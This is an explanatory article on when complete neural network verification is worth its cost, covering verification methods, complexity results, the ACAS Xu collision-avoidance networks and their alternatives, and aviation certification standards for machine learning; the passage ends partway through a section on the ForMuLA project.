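# When complete neural network verification is worth its computational cost

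## What a complete verifier decides and why it is expensive

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish how software behaves. Testing runs a trained network on a finite list of inputs, whereas a verifier treats the network as a mathematical function and reasons about all of the infinitely many inputs in a region. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its decision table needs more than 2 GB of memory, so researchers compressed it into 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted that earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. They objected that simulation cannot rule out a fault between the simulated points of a continuous function.

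Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves that a network satisfies a stated property or finds an input that violates it. A run may take seconds, or it may take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

### Networks, properties and outcomes

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. Most work on complete verification concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU unit has an active mode, in which its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and an inactive mode, in which it outputs zero. If every unit's mode is fixed, the network computes a single linear function. A ReLU network is therefore continuous and piecewise linear.

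A property has the form "for every x in the input region, f(x) lies in the safe set". The input region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For ACAS Xu, one property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. For an image classifier, the usual property is local robustness, meaning that the predicted class is the same for every image within a small distance of a given image.

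Verifiers generally search for a counterexample, an input in the region on which the network violates the property. The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, writes its specifications this way. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each file describes what a counterexample would look like, and the property holds if nothing fits the description. A run can prove the property, return a counterexample, or end inconclusively because it hit a time or memory limit or the bounds were too loose.

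A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if it is sound and, given enough time, always ends with a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is also sound, but it may stop without an answer. Completeness assumes unlimited time, so a complete verifier with a one-hour limit can also end without an answer. The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for an inconclusive result, and -150 for a wrong answer, because an unsound answer is much worse than none.

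*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between complete and incomplete verifiers in terms of the largest amount by which the output exceeds its limit anywhere in the region. The property holds exactly when that amount is zero or less. An incomplete verifier computes an upper bound on it, while a complete verifier computes the exact value or at least determines its sign.

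### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

If u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(x − 0.5), then f = u − 2v. The property to verify is that f never exceeds 0.6. A graph shows that f is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The property therefore holds, since the maximum of f is 0.1 below the limit. With five inputs, let alone five thousand, nobody can draw the graph, so a verifier needs another method.

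Interval arithmetic takes the least computation. Over the region, u lies between 0 and 1 and v between 0 and 0.5, so u − 2v is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is sound but inconclusive, because it is above 0.6. It is loose because it combines u = 1 with v = 0, but u reaches 1 only at x = 1, where v is 0.5.

A relaxation is a simpler, looser description of the network that includes all its real behaviour. The triangle relaxation keeps the link between each unit's output and its input. If a unit's input s ranges from l below zero to h above zero, the relaxation allows any output t with t ≥ 0, t ≥ s and t ≤ h(s − l)/(h − l). The allowed pairs (s, t) form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. In the example, this gives u ≤ (x + 1)/2, v ≥ 0 and v ≥ x − 0.5. The upper limit on v doesn't matter, because a larger v only lowers f. The largest value of u − 2v under these constraints is 0.75, at x = 0.5,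 which improves on the bound of 1 but is still inconclusive.

Splitting on the sign of x gives two cases. If x ≤ 0, both units are inactive and f = 0. If x ≥ 0, then u = x, so f = x − 2v, which has a maximum of 0.5 at x = 0.5. Since f stays below 0.6 in both cases, the property is proved. The unit v can still be in either mode when x ≥ 0, but the verifier doesn't need to split on it because v's relaxation is already tight at x = 0.5, where the maximum occurs.

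If the limit is 0.4 instead, the second case still has a maximum of 0.5, and this time running the network at x = 0.5 confirms that its output reaches that value. So x = 0.5 is a counterexample, which anyone can check with one evaluation of the network. The proof for 0.6 is harder to check, because a reader has to confirm that the two cases cover the region and that each bound is right.

### Three families of complete procedure

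Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has any solution. Reluplex, the SMT procedure of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear constraints. It lets a trial solution violate some of the ReLUs, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two modes only after repeated repairs fail. For the limit 0.6, the solver looks for an x with u − 2v ≥ 0.6. If it splits on u, there are two cases. If u is inactive, the output is −2v, which cannot be positive. If u is active, then x = u ≥ 0.6 + 2v ≥ 0.6, so x − 0.5 is positive and v must be active too, without a second split. The output is then x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which reaches 0.6 only if x ≤ 0.4. That contradicts x ≥ 0.6, so no counterexample exists. For the limit 0.4, the solver looks for an output of at least 0.41. It can raise u to 0.41, repair the mismatch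 by moving x to 0.41, and stop without splitting. This x is a counterexample, though not the worst one.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) encodes the problem for a general optimiser, using a 0-or-1 variable for the mode of each undecided unit. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) and *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) both give versions of the encoding. For u, the constraints are u ≥ 0, u ≥ x, u ≤ a and u ≤ x + 1 − a. Setting a = 1 forces u = x, and a = 0 forces u = 0. The optimiser first lets a take fractional values, which reproduces the triangle relaxation exactly and gives a maximum of 0.75 at a = 0.75. It then tries a = 0, which gives 0, and a = 1, which gives 0.5. The true maximum is therefore 0.5, so one run decides both limits, 0.6 and 0.4, and shows how much margin there is. The encoding needs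 finite bounds on the input of every unit, which a bounded input region supplies.

Branch and bound, as verification researchers use the term, keeps this search over cases but replaces the general optimiser with a bounding routine built for networks. The routine puts a single straight line under or over each ReLU and propagates the lines through the network, instead of solving a linear program. In the case x ≥ 0, v is at least 0.5·(x − 0.5), so f ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which settles the case. The slope, here 0.5, has to be chosen, and a poor choice gives a loose bound. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2026, improves its bounds by gradient ascent and runs the propagation on graphics processors; for smaller networks it also uses a mixed-integer formulation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, regard branch and bound with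 optimisable linear bounds as the most effective approach at present.

These families overlap. MILP optimisers use branch and bound internally, and Reluplex tightens bounds as it runs. All three also rely on the fact that fixing the modes of enough units turns a hard problem into an easy linear one.

### Why the cost can explode

A ReLU unit is unstable if its input can be negative or positive within the input region. With k unstable units there are up to 2^k combinations of modes, and a verifier that examined them all would solve a linear problem for each. In the example, k is 2, but only three of the four combinations can occur (v is never active while u is inactive), and two cases were enough. If all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

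A cleverer method probably cannot avoid the explosion in general, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in time polynomial in the size of the problem. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for one would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

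Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The claim still holds, but both halves of the original proof had gaps. To show that the problem is hard, they translated logical formulas into networks, with one input for each true-or-false variable. The translation needs a small sub-network that accepts only inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that the original sub-network accepts every input between 0 and 1, so the network has solutions that correspond to no assignment of truth values. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but didn't show that its numbers need only a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of unit modes, which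 leaves a linear program solvable in polynomial time. An earlier version of their work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), notes that Katz and colleagues had by then repaired the hardness proof in an extended paper, but not the membership proof.

The repair also led to a stronger result, that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. In another restricted class, it stays NP-hard even when weights and biases take only three values: one negative, one positive, and zero. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving one output never exceeds a limit is coNP-hard (the counterpart of NP-hard for proving that no counterexample exists). This holds for a single hidden layer, any limit, and any input region with nonzero volume. Simplifying the architecture therefore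 does not by itself remove the hardness.

The running time also depends on the number of inputs. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units has at most on the order of n^(hd) linear pieces. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that going through the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds (roughly, that solving logical formulas takes exponential time). For a fixed depth and few inputs, this method takes polynomial time, which is encouraging for small controllers. But with enough layers the problem is NP-hard even for one input, and for an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the formula gives about 10^51 pieces.

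### Why the worst case is a poor forecast

Katz and colleagues got very different figures from these when they ran Reluplex. Proving one of the "never clear of conflict" properties on 42 networks took 52,080 splits, or about 1,240 per network. They often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds settled the rest. But another property took 548,496 splits on a single network, and a third property timed out. All of these networks had the same architecture, so the number of units cannot account for the difference.

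In the small example, raising the limit from 0.6 to 0.8 lets the triangle relaxation prove the property without any split, because its bound of 0.75 is now below the limit. Restricting x to at most 0.4 keeps v inactive, which leaves one unstable unit instead of two. The network is the same in both cases. Verification time depends on how many units are unstable in the region, how tight the bounds are, and how much margin the property has. If the property is false, it also depends on luck, because the verifier may find a counterexample on its first try. Sälzer and Lange give some theoretical support for this account by arguing that the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

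Soltanalian tested a version of the idea that hard cases depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which training would never produce. He added small random noise to every weight and bias of a worst-case network and proved that no complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all such noisy networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve everything in NP quickly. The result is from a single-author preprint written with substantial help from language models, so it deserves some caution. Soltanalian also says that it does not predict how hard trained networks are to verify. He lists several features that could still make a case easy, including few unstable units, a fixed number of inputs, and margins that arise in training. The only reliable way to learn how much computation a particular proof needs is to attempt it.

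### What the certainty buys

Someone deciding whether to attempt complete verification should compare it with the evidence available from the next less demanding method, not with having no evidence. If the requirement in the example were f ≤ 0.8, a complete verifier would add nothing, because the relaxation already proves it. At 0.6 the relaxation fails, and the alternative might be a million random tests without a failure. That would be good evidence that violations are rare but weak evidence that there are none, because if one input in a billion breaks the property, a million independent random tests will miss it about 99.9% of the time. A complete proof would rule out even these rare violations. How much this is worth depends on what a single violation would do, and on whether anything, such as an attacker or a feedback loop, might steer the system towards one.

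Complete verification has drawbacks beyond computing time. Manino and colleagues put the practical ceiling at a few million neurons, even for favourable properties such as robustness, so requiring a proof may mean choosing a smaller network. Developers can also use certified training, which makes a network easier to verify but usually less accurate. A smaller or less accurate network may perform worse on ordinary inputs, which are nearly all it receives, and a proof doesn't make up for that. The proof also covers only the property as specified, for an idealised network that computes without rounding error. A complete verifier is worth running when a rare violation would do enough harm to justify these sacrifices and less demanding methods can't rule it out.

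## Deciding whether the component should be a neural network at all

A verifier has to search through combinations of unit modes only because the component is a neural network. If a table or a decision tree can do the same job, developers can check it with much simpler methods. ACAS Xu's designers, for example, already had a working table and turned to networks only because the table was too big.

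### How ACAS Xu became a set of networks

ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities and earns a reward or a penalty. Dynamic programming then works backwards through the encounter and gives every advisory a in every state s a score:

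Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, which penalises collisions and disruptive alerts. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the next advisories a′. In operation, the system issues the advisory with the highest score.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the resulting table. Each state has seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The full table takes hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly cut it by a factor of 180, to 120 million states with five scores each. At 4 bytes per score, that is 2.4 GB, which matches the usual figure of "over 2 GB". Certifying new hardware is slow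 and expensive. Existing avionics had no formal limit on table size, but Julian and colleagues considered anything under 120 MB sufficient.

The first version was a single network that needed 2.4 MB. Its best advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states. Even so, in 1.5 million simulated encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions fell from 1.55 per 10,000 with the table to 1.27 with the network, probably because the network varies smoothly between grid points, whereas the table returns the nearest entry.

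But the network took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table. So the developers split the table into 45 parts, by previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and trained a small network on each. The first set of small networks had more near-collisions than an updated table (1.85 against 1.47 per 10,000). After changes to the training data, the rate fell to 1.45, with slightly more reversals of advice. These networks had six hidden layers of 45 units, while the public ones that verification researchers use have six layers of 50. With five inputs and five outputs, a public network has 300 + 5 × 2,550 + 255 = 13,305 parameters. At 4 bytes per parameter, each network takes 53 KB and all 45 take about 2.4 MB.

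Most of the table's memory holds scores. Three bits are enough to identify one of five advisories, so a table that stored only the best advisory for each state would take 45 MB and fit the memory budget. But ACAS Xu needs the scores, because it averages them over several possible states to allow for sensor error and combines them across intruders when there is more than one.

### Checking a table, a tree or an ensemble

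A table is finite, so a program can check a property by reading every entry that applies in the input region. The developer also needs an argument about inputs that fall between entries. If the system uses the nearest entry, that argument is short, because every input gets the answer of an entry that the program has checked. Some implementations instead interpolate the scores, taking a weighted average of the scores at the corners of a grid cell, with no negative weights. If one advisory has the highest score at every corner, it also has the highest score throughout the cell, so only cells where the highest-scoring advisory differs between corners need further checking.

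The same method works for a network if the system rounds its inputs to a grid. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for simplified open-source versions of the collision-avoidance tables, comparing networks with the tables at every grid point and storing the disagreements in a backup table. The vertical system has about 36.5 million points. A full check would take less than half an hour without a verifier, at the 46 microseconds per evaluation measured on a desktop processor. But the guarantee covers only the grid points, and rounding also removes the smooth behaviour between grid points that probably made Julian and colleagues' network safer than its table.

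A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as "distance below 5,000 feet", and returns the output stored at the leaf it reaches. The tests on the way to a leaf define a box of inputs. To verify a property, a program searches the leaves for one whose box overlaps the input region and whose output is unsafe. If it finds none, the property is proved. Otherwise, any point in the overlap is a counterexample. This procedure is complete, and its running time grows only linearly with the size of the tree. For 10,000 leaves and five inputs, it needs about 50,000 interval comparisons.

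This advantage disappears when a model adds up the outputs of many trees, as random forests and boosted trees do. The verifier then has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8^100 = 2^300 combinations, the same as the number of activation patterns for an ACAS Xu network with all 300 ReLUs unstable. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that deciding whether any input gives a positive output is NP-complete. The proof takes a logical formula with m clauses and builds one tree per clause. Each tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and −m if it is false. The outputs add up to m if every clause is true, but a single false clause brings the total to −1 or less. So a positive output is possible exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true.

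As with networks, worst-case hardness doesn't mean that every case is hard. Kantchelian and colleagues encoded real ensembles as mixed-integer programs and found the running times acceptable. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) puts the time at up to an hour per adversarial example, depending on the size of the model. In a digit-recognition test, Kantchelian and colleagues also found ordinary tree ensembles easier to fool than any other model they compared, including a neural network. Retraining a boosted-tree model on adversarial examples made it harder to fool by changing only a few pixels but, as the 2019 paper points out, weaker against attacks that limit the overall size of the changes instead of their number. A developer who replaces a network with a forest to make verification easier may therefore gain nothing.

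### What developers lost by replacing the network

Julian and colleagues tried single decision trees before they settled on networks. Trees of up to 100 MB, about forty times the network's size, chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of states, three times the network's rate. They thought this could change the system's performance significantly, but they reported no simulated encounters with the trees. The network's results suggest that disagreement with the table predicts collision risk poorly, so the trees' higher disagreement rate is weaker evidence against them than it appears.

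The more recent *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) avoids approximation altogether. It compresses a larger set of five tables, each with about 90 million states and taking up 944 MB. A binary decision diagram is a graph of yes-or-no tests on the bits of the input. It stores identical parts only once, which saves a lot of space here because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. The five diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB in total, and give the same advisory as the tables in every state. Part of the reduction comes from dropping the scores, so Boniol and colleagues suggest about 94 MB per table as a fairer baseline. The diagrams are still 30 to 50 times smaller than that. On a desktop computer, evaluating a diagram took 0.45 microseconds on average, compared with 1.6 for a network.

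Verification is also simple. A program intersects the diagram with the input region and the set of unsafe advisories, and the property holds if the intersection is empty. Boniol and colleagues used this to check the ten properties from the Reluplex work, and four failed on at least one table. Two of the four originally concerned score values, which the diagrams don't store, so those two results need some caution. For every failure, they confirmed the counterexample in the original table. A network trained to copy a table can satisfy a property the table violates only by departing from the table.

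They also compared five of the public networks with their own tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" states but only 57% to 70% of the states that call for a turn. That gap is large, but Julian and colleagues had trained the networks on different tables, which may explain part of it.

Most learned controllers are not approximations of an existing table. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VIPER, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained network. VIPER repeatedly runs the current tree, labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would take, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would reduce future reward the most. For the video game Pong, with seven numerical inputs, VIPER produced a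 tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score. A similar method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

Bastani and colleagues then measured how far five game states could change before the action changed. This took just under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network trained on the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Newer verifiers would probably narrow this gap.

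Researchers tried to prove that a 31-node decision tree, extracted from a neural network, never loses a simplified version of Pong. This is harder than checking leaves one by one, because the proof has to follow the ball and the paddle over many steps. The solver found a starting position from which the paddle misses the ball. The researchers added one node to fix this and then proved the property, all in a few seconds. The original network did not fail from that position, but they had no way to tell whether it failed from others. A proof about an extracted tree covers only the tree, so the developer has to deploy the tree to benefit from the proof.

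VIPER did worse on a harder task, controlling a simulated running robot. Its tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER does not find the best tree of a given size, so some of this loss may be avoidable.

A developer can sometimes avoid verifying the final model. Some software constructs a controller together with a proof that it is correct, but stores it as a huge table. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) converts such tables into decision trees that reproduce them exactly. An exact tree keeps the properties of the original controller (*dtControl 2.0*, 2021). In one example, a heating controller for ten rooms had 52,488 table entries. A standard algorithm produced a tree with 8,648 decision nodes, but the new method needed only three. The table often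 allowed several safe actions in a state, and the new method chose the one that was most common overall. Five of the ten case studies gave trees with fewer than ten decision nodes.

Trees can become smaller still if they don't have to be exact. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose how much performance to give up. In its example of a robot crossing a grid, the exact tree from the earlier tool had 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduced it to 21 with no loss, and accepting a loss of at most 0.001 in the probability of success reduced it to five. But that bound applies to the overall probability of success from the starting state. The smaller tree may still act badly in a state that rarely occurs, so the bound cannot replace a proof that a property holds for every input in a region.

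### Whether people need to understand the model

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models that people can understand, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people never try to build an interpretable model, and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque one.

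Rudin mainly criticizes the explanations that people attach to opaque models. A complete proof is different because it is exact about the property it covers. Her preference for understandable models still matters for verification, though, because a proof covers only the faults that someone thought to specify. For example, Ashok and colleagues converted a cruise controller into a small tree and noticed that the controller slowed the car when the car in front was far away. The controller was correct for the model its designers had used, but that model was wrong, so verifying the controller against it could not have revealed the error.

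A computer can check every leaf of a tree with 9,757 nodes almost instantly, even though nobody can take in the whole tree. The usual objection to simpler models, that they grow too large to read when the task is difficult, therefore has little force against the claim that they are easier to verify. It is a good objection to the claim that they are easier to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person cannot work through VIPER's deep trees by hand, and even the exact ACAS Xu diagrams become about 1.5 million lines of C code. A stronger objection to simpler models is that they may lose accuracy, which developers can measure only by building one.

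### A test for the choice

Whether a table is possible depends on the number of inputs and the memory limit. With 40 levels per input, a table needs 64,000 entries for three inputs, about 100 million for five, and about 160 billion for seven. If the table fits, a network is justified only if it has another advantage, such as better behaviour between grid points. If the table is somewhat too large and the component only has to choose among a few actions, exact compression is worth trying next. Memory limits also change. Christensen and colleagues cite a current flight management computer with 512 MB, over four times the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues were aiming for.

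If a component has too many inputs for a lookup table, the developer can train the largest decision tree that fits and compare it with the network. The comparison should use an operational outcome, such as collisions per encounter, because agreement with a reference can mislead. Easy verification does not justify choosing a tree that causes more accidents than the network.

How much work a decision tree would save depends on how hard the network is to verify, so it makes sense to try verifying the intended properties on the network first. If a complete verifier settles all of them overnight, the tree saves one night of computing and some effort in justifying the verifier, which would rarely make up for a noticeable loss of performance. If the verifier times out on important properties, a small loss may be acceptable in exchange for an answer.

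This test would favour the binary decision diagrams, which are exact, fast and easy to check, if ACAS Xu faced only one intruder at a time and knew its exact position. But the real system has to combine scores across intruders and uncertain measurements. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. Until someone solves that problem, there is still a case for using the networks, and so for verifying them.

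## Finding out what certification standards require

A developer who wants to put a neural network on an aircraft has to convince an aviation authority that the network is safe, so the value of a proof depends partly on which of the authority's requirements it would satisfy. The main standard for aviation software allows but doesn't require developers to replace some testing with proof. The rules for machine learning are unfinished, and so far the authorities treat proof as one possible form of evidence.

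### How assurance levels set the amount of evidence

Before writing software for an aircraft, engineers do a functional hazard assessment to determine what would happen if each function failed. Each piece of software is then assigned a design assurance level (DAL) based on the worst failure it could contribute to. DO-178C, which the American and European authorities both accept as the standard for airborne software, lists objectives for each level.

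| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Number of objectives | Code that the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement and decision, with each condition shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major: significantly reduced safety margins | 62 | Every statement |
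| D | Minor: slightly reduced safety margins | 26 | No requirement |

DO-178C sets no objectives for Level E software, which cannot affect safety. At higher levels, people who did not do the work must check more of it. The standard doesn't set a permitted failure rate for software, because the numerical targets apply to whole systems.

The coverage requirement is meant to catch unintended behaviour. Developers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that no test has reached. Such code points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for. This doesn't work for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage. The code for an ACAS Xu network, for example, is a few loops that multiply, add and apply the ReLU. Almost any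 input leaves some units active and others inactive, so one run executes every statement and both branches of the ReLU. The network's behaviour depends on its 13,305 parameters, and nobody can trace any of them to a requirement. Authorities therefore need other evidence that training has not introduced unintended behaviour, and a proof could supply some of it.

### What DO-333 accepts

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, explains how a developer can use mathematical analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The analysis must be sound, but DO-333 does not require it to be complete. If the analysis raises a false alarm about a property or ends without an answer, the developer has to verify that property in some other way, but the method remains acceptable.

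Under DO-333, a proof from a relaxation is as good as one from a complete verifier. If the relaxation fails to prove a requirement, the developer can test the requirement instead of running a complete verifier. A complete verifier therefore helps with certification only when it proves something a relaxation cannot and the proof is worth more than the tests it replaces.

In DO-333, "completeness" refers to the requirements. A developer who wants to replace coverage analysis with proof must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output. The properties that researchers usually verify specify much less. "Never output clear of conflict when an intruder is directly ahead" allows a turn in either direction and doesn't cover other encounters. The ACAS Xu table is much closer to a full specification because it gives a best advisory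 for every state. But Julian and colleagues' first network disagreed with the table in about 2% of states, so an attempt to prove that they agree would have failed.

Even with a proof, developers must still run tests on the target computer, because an analysis of the software alone might miss a problem with the hardware. They must also justify the assumptions behind the analysis, which for most network verifiers include arithmetic without rounding error. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) has clarified that when developers use formal methods on the executable code, the objectives for the code stay the same, but the objectives for checking the verification results change.

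### Europe's rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on AI, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works alongside them under their oversight (Level 2). The paper is not law, but EASA uses it as the basis for special conditions when a company applies for approval early.

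The paper's central idea is learning assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants have to measure the model's performance on independent data, show that it can withstand small perturbations and adverse conditions, and give quantifiable bounds on generalisation (how well it performs on inputs it has not seen). A verifier is most obviously useful for small perturbations, because local robustness means withstanding them. Generalisation bounds are usually statistical and hold only at a stated level of confidence. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a formal alternative from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that aims for a mathematical guarantee.

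None of this makes proof compulsory. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA is still exploring formal methods as an acceptable means of compliance. In European aviation law, an acceptable means of compliance is one way to meet a rule, and an applicant can propose another. Even if formal methods gain this status, developers will probably still be able to offer other evidence.

EASA also restricts where developers can use networks. Initially, it will accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no level A or B items, and only models trained offline by supervised learning. Developers can't avoid the restriction by presenting the network as a small part of a larger system, because the network must meet the full requirements of its own level.

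EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation was due to close in February 2026, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that it closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the planned date, but in September AVweb still described it as a future step.

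In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (Level 3). The second issue concentrated on supervised learning, so the addition of reinforcement learning matters for learned controllers like those that VIPER turns into decision trees.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

The document most likely to become the machine learning equivalent of DO-178C is ARP6983/ED-324, which has two names because SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it together. An August 2025 presentation, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date. At the time, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot.

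The committee missed that target. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and the working group's page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked use cases and other supporting information are due in June 2027. Until the standard is published, developers can plan only from drafts, which the committee can still change.

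The first version of the standard will cover only supervised models that don't change in operation, and only up to level C. Developers cannot use it for a component that the hazard assessment puts at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on any guidance for those levels.

The draft covers formal methods. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) announces a video in which Steve Beland of Boeing and Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace discuss their use in the standard. Neither the August presentation nor Bezzecchi and colleagues mention a requirement to supply a proof. The final wording will determine whether the standard recommends proofs or merely allows them, so it would be risky to commit to months of verification work now on the assumption that the standard will require it.

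### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. An applicant and the FAA agree on the evidence for a new technology in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such agreement, for a Collins Aerospace function that uses a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

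Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain (the conditions in which the network is meant to work), details of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper on this basis. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't mention a formal proof among the evidence, so a developer can apparently get agreement without one at the lowest level that has any objectives. But this is a single case, and we can infer little from it about what the FAA would want at level C.

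The FAA worries that ARP6983 concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants evidence about six characteristics of the model: its precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and the completeness of the data. Expected error and confidence are statistical, so a verifier cannot replace the measurements they need. A verifier is much better suited to assessing sensitivity, because it can compute a sound bound on how far the output moves anywhere in an input region.

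Sources discussing the "behaviour" characteristic use the term "unintended behaviour" differently, which could cause confusion. The FAA uses it to mean the model's output for inputs outside its operational design domain. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) also uses it for failures on inputs inside the domain but between the training examples. A proof over the whole domain would rule out violations of the proven property between training examples, but it wouldn't cover the out-of-domain inputs that concern the FAA.

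The research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and examines run-time assurance, which monitors a system in operation. The project ended in September 2024, and the report's recommendations are not FAA policy. Another FAA-sponsored report, by Paul, Prince and colleagues, builds a safety case for a system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. It bases the case on a few general properties, known as the Overarching Properties, instead of a long list of process objectives. A proof could support one of these properties, correctness, which means that the system does what its specification describes. The developer would still have to argue that the specification is right.

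### ForMuLA: a trial with the European authority

ForMuLA, a project by EASA and Collins Aerospace that finished in April 2023, is the most direct test of how proofs might fit into certification. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project studied a deep-learning model that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates, so an error would not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

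The project had two strands. Statistical methods checked the quality of the data, while formal methods checked three kinds of property: stability, robustness and monotonicity. In this setting, stability means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the estimate. For a network f, a test input x and chosen limits δ and ε, the property is:

if every component of x′ is within δ of x, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

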